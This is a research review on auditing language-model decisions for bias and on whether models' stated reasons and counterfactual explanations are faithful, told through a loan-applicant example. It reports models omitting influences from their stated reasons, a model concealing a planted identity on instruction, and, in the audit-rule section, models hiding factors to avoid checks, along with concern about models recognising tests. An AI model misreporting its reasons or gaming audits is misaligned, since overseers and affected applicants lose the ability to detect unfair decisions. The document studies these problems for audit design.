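| Formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |
| Knowledge of Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |

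The gender and race effects in hiring match the direction that Karvonen and Marks found by hand on the same résumés. The effects of writing formality and the two language skills were new findings. A dash doesn't mean that a factor had no effect. For example, correct English had a very large effect in a hiring test, 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79 percent of its responses.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the first, but treated the applicant's creditworthiness as outweighing the same ratio in the second. It didn't cite religion in either. A single reversal could be random, so the stronger evidence is the 3.7-point gap over 2,500 applications.

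In another case, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 found the income implausible for a janitor, reasonably suspected fraud and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the income strong, raised no suspicion of fraud and approved the loan.

The models cited most of the factors that affected their decisions. On the loan task, the system set aside 96 of the 99 factors that had a significant effect on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, because the model had stated them. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which starts from the same pretrained model but has no reasoning training, it set aside 104 of 107. Arcuschin and colleagues contrast these similar results with an earlier study of planted cues, where reasoning models acknowledged the cue in 59 percent of cases and ordinary models in 7 percent.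 Reasoning training may help a model acknowledge that it followed a hint without helping it report an influence like gender.

### How reliable the findings are

To test the system, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The system found 34 of the 40 secret preferences, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But the researchers had told the model to *always* approve or reject based on the factor, so the test is little evidence of how well the system detects a shift of 3 points.

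Language models also wrote the variants, and the estimates depend on what they wrote. When the researchers had the variants for nine hiring factors rewritten from scratch three times, no effect changed direction, and the estimates typically moved by less than a point. That is still a lot for an effect of 2 points. The three estimates for one gender factor were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

The model that checked the variants is hard to assess. Its scores were within one point of a human's in 80 percent of cases, but that is a loose standard on a five-point scale. The judge that looked for citations agreed with two of the researchers 84 percent of the time. It tended to find citations where the researchers found none, so its errors probably lowered the count of unstated influences.

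The 30 percent threshold seems generous given random flips, but most of the published examples are far below it, with citation rates from 1.0 to 12.4 percent. The clearest example is the effect of ethnicity on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Its size and p-value imply roughly 120 flips in favor of minority applicants and 30 against, and the model cited ethnicity in under 2 percent of them. Random flips can't explain why it cited ethnicity so rarely. Religion, at 12.4 percent, is less clear-cut. The figures imply about 350 flips, with an excess of about 90 in one direction, so even if every citation fell within those 90, the model would have left out religion in about half of them.

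A more serious weakness is that dismissing a factor counts as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned demographics most, described them in loan decisions as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If a demographic factor did shift its decisions, that statement would be false, which is arguably worse than silence, but the system would still exclude the factor because the model had mentioned it. Grok had no unstated influences in admissions, but improper factors may still have influenced it. The second condition also has no counterpart to the false-alarm rate in the word-insertion tests, so a model can pass by mentioning everything.

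All 52 effects passed the stricter paired test, although 17 have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. The mismatch comes largely from the interval method, which is designed for two separate groups and ignores the pairing. In the surname example, this method would give an interval from about −1 to 7 points, while one that used the pairing would give about 1 to 5.

A better reason to doubt the exact sizes is that estimates that have to pass a strict test tend to be too large, since a factor is more likely to pass when chance has exaggerated its effect. Arcuschin and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline cases. That is a good argument that they missed some influences, but it doesn't show that the reported gaps are too small.

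The search is better at finding influences than at ruling them out. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice. It also tests only the influences that the first model proposes. If that model never proposed Hungarian surnames, the bank would not find out whether Anna Kovacs's surname affected the decision.

### Why a shift is not yet unfairness

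Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input. By that definition, a bank's model should be biased against high debt. Whether a shift is unfair depends on what the decision is for and whether the attribute is legitimately relevant to it, neither of which can be determined from the statistics.

It can be difficult to judge whether a factor should influence a decision. An employer could reasonably prefer correct English for a job that involves writing to customers. In a loan application, however, grammatical mistakes probably reveal little about whether the applicant will repay, and penalizing them could put immigrants at a disadvantage. The bank would have to decide whether grammar is an acceptable factor, and if it is, the model should include it in its stated reasons.

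The consistent direction of the gender and race effects needs similarly careful interpretation. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against women and minorities, but they have no direct evidence for this. Comparing models before and after that training would be a better test. Other features of the applications might also contribute, since a female name can have a different effect beside a stereotypically male occupation, and the hiring task covered only one kind of job. Whatever the cause, the gaps are not harmless, because a preference for minority applicants is a preference based on ethnicity, which most of Karvonen and Marks's instructions had told the models not to have.

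### What the reasons add to an audit

An audit of decisions alone would have found the 3.7-point effect of religion. Checking the stated reasons as well shows that the bank could not have discovered the effect by reading them. An auditor can then separate the influences that ordinary monitoring would catch from those that need paired tests. For QwQ-32B's loan decisions, this would have cut the list of factors needing paired tests from 99 to 3.

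The reasons are also more informative when compared in pairs. The two texts about the janitor show that the model treated his income as doubtful in one version and accepted it in the other. The bank could respond by requiring proof of income from everyone. The texts don't prove that the suspicion of fraud caused the rejection, since the model's answer may have been determined before it generated the reasons, but they give the bank a specific explanation to test.

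Stated reasons are much less useful as a substitute for the paired test. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6 in most cases. Arcuschin's group also showed that a model can stop mentioning an influence that still affects its answers. They told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a radical Republican, which raised its rate of agreement by 32 points. The model mentioned this identity in 48 percent of cases. When they also told it to conceal the identity, it never mentioned it, and the effect on agreement was 39 points.

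The fourth claim, that auditors can use a model's stated reasons, is therefore true only in a limited form. A reason that cites the surname gives auditors good grounds to investigate, but even a thousand reasons that never mention it would not show that the bank's model ignores the surname.

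## What a counterfactual audit can establish

A model's stated reasons can't show that its decision was free of improper influence, so a bank has to test the decisions themselves. But such tests on language models have produced conflicting results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits, of which two found that models favored women and minorities, four found penalties against them, and two found a mixture. Results can conflict even for a single model. In one audit, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among several job candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one at a time.

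### Two large audits with different results

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the paired-résumé design on 14 models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

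GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. Its answer was yes for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those results remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.9 points, while most later models favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

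Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations. That may be right, but a single model represents the older generation. The later models also vary a lot. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favor of Black names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none.

Lukk attributes the conflicting results to the format of the question. When 14 models assessed requests for charitable aid, they rated minority claimants slightly higher when assessing claimants one at a time, but ranked some of them lower when comparing claimants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each domain, they combined 12 applications with 40 names. The models rated an application from 1 to 5,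 gave a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

The audit had 36 planned comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four group contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rate of yes answers differed by only 0.2 percentage points between Black and White names.

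The two audits conflict less than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran's models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. Both 95 percent intervals exclude zero, but neither difference remains significant after the correction. Most of Gao's later models show a difference in the same direction.

The choice of applications may explain more of the conflict. A gap of 0.2 points is about one decision in 600, so names seem to have changed almost no hiring decisions. There were only 12 applications, and most may have been such clear cases that no name would have changed the decision. Gao's group used about 6,000 job postings with four pairs each, which probably included many more borderline candidates. Neither paper tests this explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts also contained little detail, and Karvonen and Marks had found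 much larger gaps after adding realistic detail about the employer.

Two other audits from 2026 also found small effects or none. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models in the same three domains, using prompts that gave the models increasing agency. The group labels mattered in 4 of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. All four were in hiring, and White male names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a narrower correction within one model, and all six favored Black patients.

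In recent models, the gaps are usually small and mostly favor women and minorities, as in Arcuschin's automated search. A bank can't infer from these results how its own model treats the applications it receives.

### When a null result means something

An audit that finds no significant difference may have had nothing to find, or it may have been too small. The *detection floor* helps to distinguish these. It is the smallest true effect that the audit would detect 80 percent of the time:

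detection floor = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the audit. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level. For four audits in five to produce a significant estimate, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 from zero.

In the hypothetical test of 1,000 loan applications under the surnames Kovacs and Miller, 90 decisions flipped. The standard error is 0.94 percentage points, so the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is about 2.6 points. With 100 applications and the same flip rate, the smallest detectable gap would be about 8.4 points. A bank that ran the smaller test and found no gap would have learned very little, because the gaps in Arcuschin's search averaged 3.4 points.

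The table gives the floors for Vohra and Ravikiran's rating and ranking tests, next to the effects that Lukk had reported for charitable aid.

| Test | Detection floor | Lukk's effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.090 |
| Rating, lending | 0.042 points | 0.090 |
| Rating, triage | 0.026 points | 0.090 |
| Ranking, hiring | 0.251 positions | 0.067 |
| Ranking, hiring, with extra data | 0.074 positions | 0.067 |
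| Ranking, lending | 0.132 positions | 0.067 |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.067 |

The rating tests were sensitive enough, but the smallest effect that the first ranking test in hiring could detect was almost four times the effect in dispute. The researchers disclose that they collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applications after seeing that result.

An *equivalence test* goes further by checking whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. The auditor sets a margin in advance and concludes that the effect is smaller than the margin only if the whole 90 percent interval lies within it. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's two effects as margins. Their hiring data put the rating difference below 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090, and the ranking difference below 0.052 positions, inside the margin of 0.067.

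These bounds are the best evidence in the paper, but the equivalence test for ranking compares Black and White names, so it doesn't rule out a penalty against Asian applicants the size of Lukk's 0.067 penalty against Asian claimants. Testing against a margin from an earlier study also shows only that an effect is smaller than the earlier one. A bank would still have to decide how large an effect it could tolerate.

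A single audit can provide conclusive evidence about one outcome and almost no evidence about another. Young and Matthews showed that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, using 50 cases written by a clinician. But their first study, with six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids.

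A third check uses *planted disparities*, differences of known size that the auditor adds to see whether the analysis recovers them. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated the disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and the one of 0.25 as 0.19, both clearly above zero. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that include zero. The analysis would therefore have detected a large disparity, but not one of the size in dispute. Planting differences in the rankings also tests only the statistics, not whether the models noticed the names. Arcuschin's group ran a more complete test by secretly instructing a model to favor certain applicants.

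Vohra and Ravikiran don't rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in lending or triage, or a reversal in audits that forbid ties. They mostly ran the models with reasoning switched off, and they signaled race and gender only by name. When they gave the same five models Lukk's original aid requests, both effects were in the published direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero. They therefore conjecture that something about the aid requests may produce the reversal.

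### Differences that the audit itself produces

In the disguised rankings, where the four applications differed in quality as well as in name, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects is uncertain and may be zero, so listing order mattered about as much as any demographic effect. A bank that ranks applications in batches should shuffle their order.

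The choice of noise measure can also create an apparent disparity. A model often gives slightly different scores when it sees the same application twice, so auditors use the difference between two runs as a baseline. Morla and colleagues point out that this baseline is too low for an audit that reports the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups, because six random draws spread further apart on average than two. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 2.53σ for six draws and 1.13σ for two, so the gap looks 2.25 times as large as the noise even when no group differs. In an earlier draft of their paper, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and treated it as substantial disparity.

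A single name can also distort an audit's result. Young and Matthews found that Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names they used. Other patients scored 0.133 points above Greg Baker but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh. They didn't formally test the difference between the two names, but an audit that used Greg Baker as its only White male name might have found a bias against White men.

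Vohra and Ravikiran made a mistake of this kind and describe it in full. When they reworded the instructions for the hiring ratings, applications with Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points. Their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those paired with White names. On shared applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01.

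### Whether models recognize an audit

A model that recognizes a fairness test might behave better during it. To check for recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the request contained one application under four names, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time. When asked to answer in their own words, they described it that way 89 percent of the time.

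The results for disguised audits depend on the question format. When the models chose from a list, they called 70 percent of disguised rankings fairness tests, but they said the same of 74 percent of placebo rankings, which had no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they called only 2 percent of the disguised rankings fairness tests, so the list apparently suggests the answer.

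The models also gave tied ranks to identical applications in every undisguised test, so an undisguised side-by-side test can't measure a preference. The ties don't show that the models were concealing one, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and a tie is the right answer for applications of equal merit. Lukk's models similarly split money almost equally between identical appeals. When they divided $10,000, the differences by race averaged $36 in undisguised tests and $121 in disguised ones.

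An auditor who submits one application per session largely avoids the problem. The models' responses never described an application submitted alone as a fairness test.

### What changing a name changes

A paired test shows that the name made a difference. Auditors usually want to attribute that difference to race or gender, which requires that changing the name change nothing else, but it usually does. When Morla and colleagues checked what the names they used conveyed, impressions of social class varied with impressions of race. Names also suggest age, region and how familiar a family is in the country.

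In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with three other demographic signals: dialect, earlier conversations with the user, and an explicit label such as "Black male". They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. For each signal, they recorded how the answers differed from those given without a signal.

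If the models were responding to a stable concept of the group, different signals for the same group should have changed the answers in the same way. On average, the correlation between them was only 0.66, compared with 0.98 for Black and White users signaled in the same way. The way a prompt conveyed identity therefore mattered more than the identity itself. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favorable answers for Black users and others to less favorable ones.

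A null result for names is little evidence about dialect, which might reach a bank through an applicant's written statement. A positive result also doesn't show what the model reacted to. If changing Anna Kovacs's surname to Miller gets her loan approved, the model may have reacted to Hungarian ancestry, to a guess about immigration, or to a name that was rare in its training data. The distinction may not matter for her complaint, since none of these bears on whether she can repay. It does matter when the bank tries to fix the problem, because hiding surnames would remove only one of the signals.

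### Changing the model's representation instead of the text

An auditor with access to the model's weights doesn't have to pick a word to stand for a group. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, left gender out of the application and varied it inside the network:

1. Find a direction in the activations that separates feminine from masculine text.
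2. Remove whatever the application's activations already contain along that direction.
3. Add the direction back, multiplied by a number λ between −1 (masculine) and 1 (feminine).
4. Fit a line to the model's predictions as λ varies. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

They applied this to 1,000 real credit profiles, asking models whether each applicant was a good or bad risk. Changing the stated gender moved Llama-3.1-8B's probability of "bad" by 0.7 points. The slope for the internal change was 5.1 points, with men the worse risk. In a simulated criminal trial, switching the defendant's words from White to African American dialect raised the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a legal model, by 2.9 points, while the slope for race was 19.7. (A slope covers only half the range of λ, so the two kinds of figure aren't on exactly the same scale.)

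The intervention could create a bias that no real applicant would meet, so the researchers also tested the model by adding first names to the credit profiles. With names that US records list for only one gender, Llama's gap between women and men was 4.3 points, close to the internal estimate. When they included all names that are at least 90 percent one gender, the gap fell to 1.3 points. The dependence on gender seems real, but its effect on most applicants is probably much smaller than the slope suggests.

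The results also depend on choices made in the method. Using a race direction from a different dataset cut Saul-7B's slope from 19.7 to 4.6. Stating the defendant's race outright lowered the conviction rate for Black defendants by 14.7 points, the opposite of the effect both slopes indicated. The internal test is a good way to find out whether a model *could* react to gender or race through signals nobody thought to test. Paired tests are still needed to measure how often it treats real applicants differently. To run the internal test, the bank would also need the model's weights, which the developers of most leading commercial models don't provide.

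### Checking stated reasons when only some can be checked

Checking a stated reason takes several runs of the model, so auditors may be able to make only a few checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way auditors choose which factors to check affects whether honest reporting is the better strategy.

In their setup, the model reports an importance p between 0 and 1 for each factor. The factor's true influence Δ is the probability that replacing it changes the decision. The auditor estimates Δ from n replacements and penalizes the model by the squared difference between its report and the estimate. If q is the chance that the auditor checks a factor, the model's expected payoff, summed over all factors, is

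payoff = −Σ q × [(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n]

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for misreporting. The second is noise in the auditor's estimate, which lowers even an honest model's payoff. When q is fixed, the noise is the same whatever the model reports, so honest reporting gives the highest payoff.

Setting q proportional to p saves money by concentrating checks on the factors the model rates as important, but it also lets the model avoid a check, and the noise that comes with it, by rating a factor at zero. If the model rates every factor at zero, the auditor checks nothing and the payoff is zero, the highest possible.

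Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring question. Candidate A, a White man, is on time and has three years' experience in the field. Candidate B, a Black woman, has five years' experience but is five minutes late. The job requires punctuality and strong qualifications, and the model picks A. Changing A's identity doesn't change the answer, but removing the punctuality requirement or reframing the question does. An honest report would therefore give the requirement and the framing a 1 each, and identity, lateness and experience a 0 each.

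Every influence in this example is exactly 0 or 1, so the noise term vanishes and the honest report scores zero, the same as a report of five zeros. The paper concludes that a model maximizing its payoff would report five zeros, but the tie gives it no reason to prefer that report. The incentive to hide a factor appears only when its influence is between 0 and 1.

Suppose instead that the requirement and the framing each change the answer half the time, and that the auditor can check one of the five factors, using three replacements. The formula gives these payoffs:

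| How the auditor chooses | Honest report | All zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to reported importance | −0.083 | 0 |
| Every factor equally likely | −0.033 | −0.133 |
| 10 percent equally, 90 percent in proportion | −0.078 | −0.013 |

Giving every factor the same chance of a check makes honesty the better choice. Zhang and colleagues recommend the compromise in the last row, in which the auditor reserves a small part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report. A 10 percent share was enough to make honesty a better choice than silence in almost all of their test cases, but the formula requires about 45 percent here. An auditor should therefore not treat 10 percent as a safe default, especially if many factors have intermediate influence.

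The experiments provide stronger support for the mathematics than for claims about how models behave today. A simulated agent that maximized its payoff hid 37 percent of all factors under proportional checking and none under fixed checking. The researchers then gave five commercial models from Alibaba and DeepSeek a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always picked the one with the highest reward, whether or not it was honest. This shows little more than an ability to compare the listed rewards. When the researchers described only the checking rule, the models adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, proportional checking led to more hiding, but the researchers treat this only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

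There is no good evidence that the bank's model would hide its use of surnames to avoid a check. The risk is greater if the bank uses the results of its checks as a training reward, because reinforcement learning could then favor explanations that leave out surnames, even if the model never reasons about avoiding checks. Pres and colleagues suggest letting the explanation determine which inputs to change. That rule could reward such omissions, so it would need some fixed checks alongside it.

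### What an audit report should contain

A reader of an audit should be able to work out what it could have missed. That requires at least the following:

- **The exact system.** This includes the model version, prompt, answer format, reasoning setting and serving software. Young and Matthews found that one set of Gemma weights recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than on their own computer. The prompt format and numerical precision also differed, so the cause is unclear, but an audit of one setup would not have covered the other.
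- **The test cases.** The report should state how many there were, how many names represented each group, and whether every group received the same applications. The cases also have to leave the model something to decide. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, the text included the patient's own pain rating, and the models simply copied it in 61 to 100 percent of responses, so identity had little chance to matter.
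- **The flips in each direction,** along with how often the decision changes when the auditor runs the same input again.
- **Every comparison the auditors made,** including those that found nothing, with a note of which they had planned in advance and how they corrected for the number of tests.
- **The sensitivity of the audit.** For a null result, this means the detection floor, a margin fixed beforehand with the reason for choosing it, and the result of a planted disparity of about that size.
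- **The rule for checking stated reasons.** The report should give the share of checks that did not depend on what the model had called important. If that share is zero, the audit has not tested the factors that the model left out.

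## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

An audit shows how a model treats groups of applicants, but Anna Kovacs wants to know what she would have to change to get the loan. She can learn this from a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a different input that would have led to a different decision. For example, the bank would have approved her if her existing repayments had been $980 a month instead of $1,100. Wachter and colleagues proposed explanations of this kind for automated decisions in 2017.

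The usual definition asks for the smallest change that works. For a model f, an input x and a measure of distance d, Kalyvas and colleagues define the counterfactual as the input x′ that minimizes

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Suppose the bank declines anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of income. With the new loan, Anna Kovacs would repay $1,400 a month out of an income of $3,200, or about 44 percent. Her limit is $1,280, so she needs to cut her existing repayments by $120 a month. Clearing all her debts would also reverse the decision, but that is far more than the bank requires.

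*Recourse* is a change that the person affected can make to obtain a different decision. Many counterfactuals don't offer it. It might be true that a loan applicant would have been approved if her surname had been Miller, and an auditor would want to know that, but it isn't advice. Telling her that she would have been approved if she had asked for $5,000 describes a different loan from the one she wants.

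The third claim for training on rationales was that a model's explanations of how its output would change if the input changed match its actual behavior. Anyone who can run the model can test a counterfactual explanation by changing the input as described and running the model again.

### Necessary and sufficient factors

"Declined because of your debts" can mean that the debts were necessary for the decision or that they were sufficient for it. A factor is *necessary* if changing it would change the decision, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the decision whatever the other factors are. If the bank sees two problems in the application, the debts and the short time in the job, the meaning of the sentence depends on how the bank combines them.

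| The bank declines if it finds | Result if she fixes only the debts | Result if she fixes only the job | The debts are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either problem | Declined | Declined | Sufficient but not necessary |
| Both problems | Approved | Approved | Necessary but not sufficient |

Under the first rule, the sentence about debts is true, but acting on it alone gets her nowhere.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested both readings. The researchers work at the bank BNY, and one of their tasks resembles bank business. A model read an invented client's profile with 18 features, chose one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three features that had influenced it most. In the other task, the model rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and named three types of risk, such as a request for illegal advice. The researchers then scored each factor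 over three runs:

necessity = share of runs in which changing only this factor changed the output

sufficiency = share of runs in which keeping only this factor preserved the output

For the client profiles, "changing" meant substituting the most different valid value, and "keeping only" meant masking the other 17 features. The table averages the results over eight systems, four of which were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning.

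| Result | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of the stated ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the stated ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor outscored a named one on necessity | 58% | 26% |
| An unnamed factor outscored a named one on sufficiency | 58% | 9% |

The stated factors were informative but unreliable. The gap between the two tasks is less meaningful than it seems, because each client profile had 15 unnamed features, and the highest of 15 noisy scores will often exceed the lowest of the three named ones. In the other task, each prompt contained only three or four types of risk, so usually at most one could be left out.

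More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of its explanations that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76 percent without reasoning to 40 percent at the highest setting. Its ranking of the factors didn't improve steadily.

The two readings also gave different rankings of the named factors. In the advisor task, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so a request for "the most important factor" is ambiguous. The size of the change also matters, because the output changed less often when Pawar and colleagues substituted a similar value instead of the most different one. Clearing all of Anna Kovacs's debts might reverse a decision even if no repayment she could afford would do so.

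### Whether models can say what would change their decisions

A model can also write the counterfactual itself. To test this, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked a model for an answer, then asked it to revise the input so that its answer would change to a specified alternative. They then gave it the revised input in a fresh session.

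Llama-3.1-70B correctly solved a math problem about someone filling a box with sweets in stages, giving the final weight as 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the first amount from two pounds to three. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when it solved it.

The table shows how often four of the seven models gave the specified answer to their own revised input, in percent.

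| Task | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-27B | Mistral-Small-24B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 90 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 67 | 100 | 53 | 34 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94 | 99 | 98 | 92 |
| Grade-school math | 13 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

These scores measure different abilities. Writing a math problem with a particular answer takes mathematical skill, and film reviews are easy for any competent model, so failure on the first task and success on the second reveal little about self-knowledge. The income task is more informative because the result depends on how the particular model weighs age, education and occupation. The models' scores on that task ranged from 34 to 100 percent.

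Mistral-Small's success on math rose from 0 to 86 percent when the earlier conversation was left in its context, because that conversation included the answer it was supposed to reach. An applicant who asks a bank's chatbot "so would you approve me then?" in the same conversation may likewise get a yes when a new application would be rejected.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that smaller models tended to do better than larger ones, but their own figures don't support this. With the basic prompt, the larger model in each family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5. The larger Llama did better on all six datasets, but the larger Mistral did better on only two. The statement also seems to contradict the finding by Kalyvas's group that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points.

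The two studies mostly agree that size helps, but the gain of 12 points per doubling shouldn't be extrapolated. The models in the later study range from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. That is about six doublings, which at 12 points each would add more than 70 points, and a success rate can't rise much further than that. The study also covered only film reviews and sentence pairs.

Both groups also tried asking the model to identify its reasons first and then edit only those parts of the input. Kalyvas and colleagues found that this made the explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. It also made them less faithful, because the edits changed the model's decision less often. The earlier study had mixed results. The same step cut Llama-3.3-70B's success rate on decisions about people from 90 to 47 percent,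 but raised Mistral-Small's on math from 0 to 72 percent.

### Removing the stated objections

A refusal usually comes with objections rather than a rewritten application that would be accepted. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests whether removing the objections reverses the refusal. In the paper, a model reads a patient's record and a clinical trial's entry criteria and decides whether the patient is eligible.

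Whenever a model answered "ineligible", the researchers extracted the objections from its explanation. A second model edited the record just enough to remove them. A third model rejected edits that missed an objection, created a new obstacle or made no clinical sense. The original model then judged the edited record.

The best of the language-model systems, GPT-4.1 with a chain of thought, changed its verdict in 65.0 percent of cases. Others ranged from 26.6 to 61.1 percent. Explicitly asking for the changes that would make the patient eligible raised one system's rate only modestly, from 48.9 to 57.7 percent.

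The remaining 35 percent are not all false explanations, since a model may have listed a genuine objection and left out another, or the edit may have failed. A clinician judged about 80 percent of a sample of the edits valid. Still, a patient who resolved every stated objection would often have been refused again.

The same researchers built an alternative called VERDICT, in which the language model only translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical constraints. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then decides eligibility. If it finds the patient ineligible, it also computes the smallest set of recorded facts that would have to change for the patient to qualify.

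A mathematical proof guarantees that changing those facts always reverses the decision in the logical version, but the proof doesn't cover the translation into logic. In 363 test cases, the researchers traced 10 wrong decisions to errors in parsing the text and 31 to assumptions about information missing from the record. VERDICT was still more accurate than every language-model system they compared it with, so guaranteeing the explanation did not reduce accuracy in this setting.

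### When a true reason is not enough

A correct explanation for a refusal can omit other barriers to approval. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars admission. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B generated the explanation that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but a family that spends down its assets and reapplies will be refused again because of the home.

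The paper calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the decision. A *reason* here is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever else changes. The rule is then simple:

An explanation gives recourse if and only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason.

If the cited facts include none from a particular reason, that reason still guarantees a refusal after they change. If they include at least one from every reason, some change to them will reverse the refusal because no reason is left intact. Citing one complete reason is therefore enough only when it shares a changeable fact with every other reason.

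If the bank declines applicants for either high debts or short employment, the two reasons have nothing in common, so Anna Kovacs needs to hear both. If the bank applies these rules only to loans without a guarantor, the reasons become "high debts and no guarantor" and "short employment and no guarantor". An explanation that gives the first reason in full then offers recourse, because finding a guarantor removes both obstacles.

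The researcher worked out every reason for every possible refusal in seven rule systems. Four control access to software, and three cover food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, in at least 95 percent of refusals with several reasons, no single reason was enough. That percentage counts each combination of facts once, so it does not estimate how many real applicants are in this position.

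Twenty models then explained refusals with several reasons.

| Models | Share of explanations that gave recourse |
| --- | --- |
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99% |

Four of the open models gave recourse in 40 to 77 percent of cases without reasoning first, and in 89 to 99 percent when they reasoned before explaining. Refusals with four or more reasons remained difficult. Of the nine models that reasoned or were commercial, six gave recourse for less than 80 percent of these refusals.

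Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for every rule that caused the refusal, helped all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent. They gained 14 to 61 points, while the commercial models gained at most 5. The explanations got longer, and in most of the small models a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant to the refusal. Arunkumar V also tried asking three small models to tell the person what to change, but this made almost no difference.

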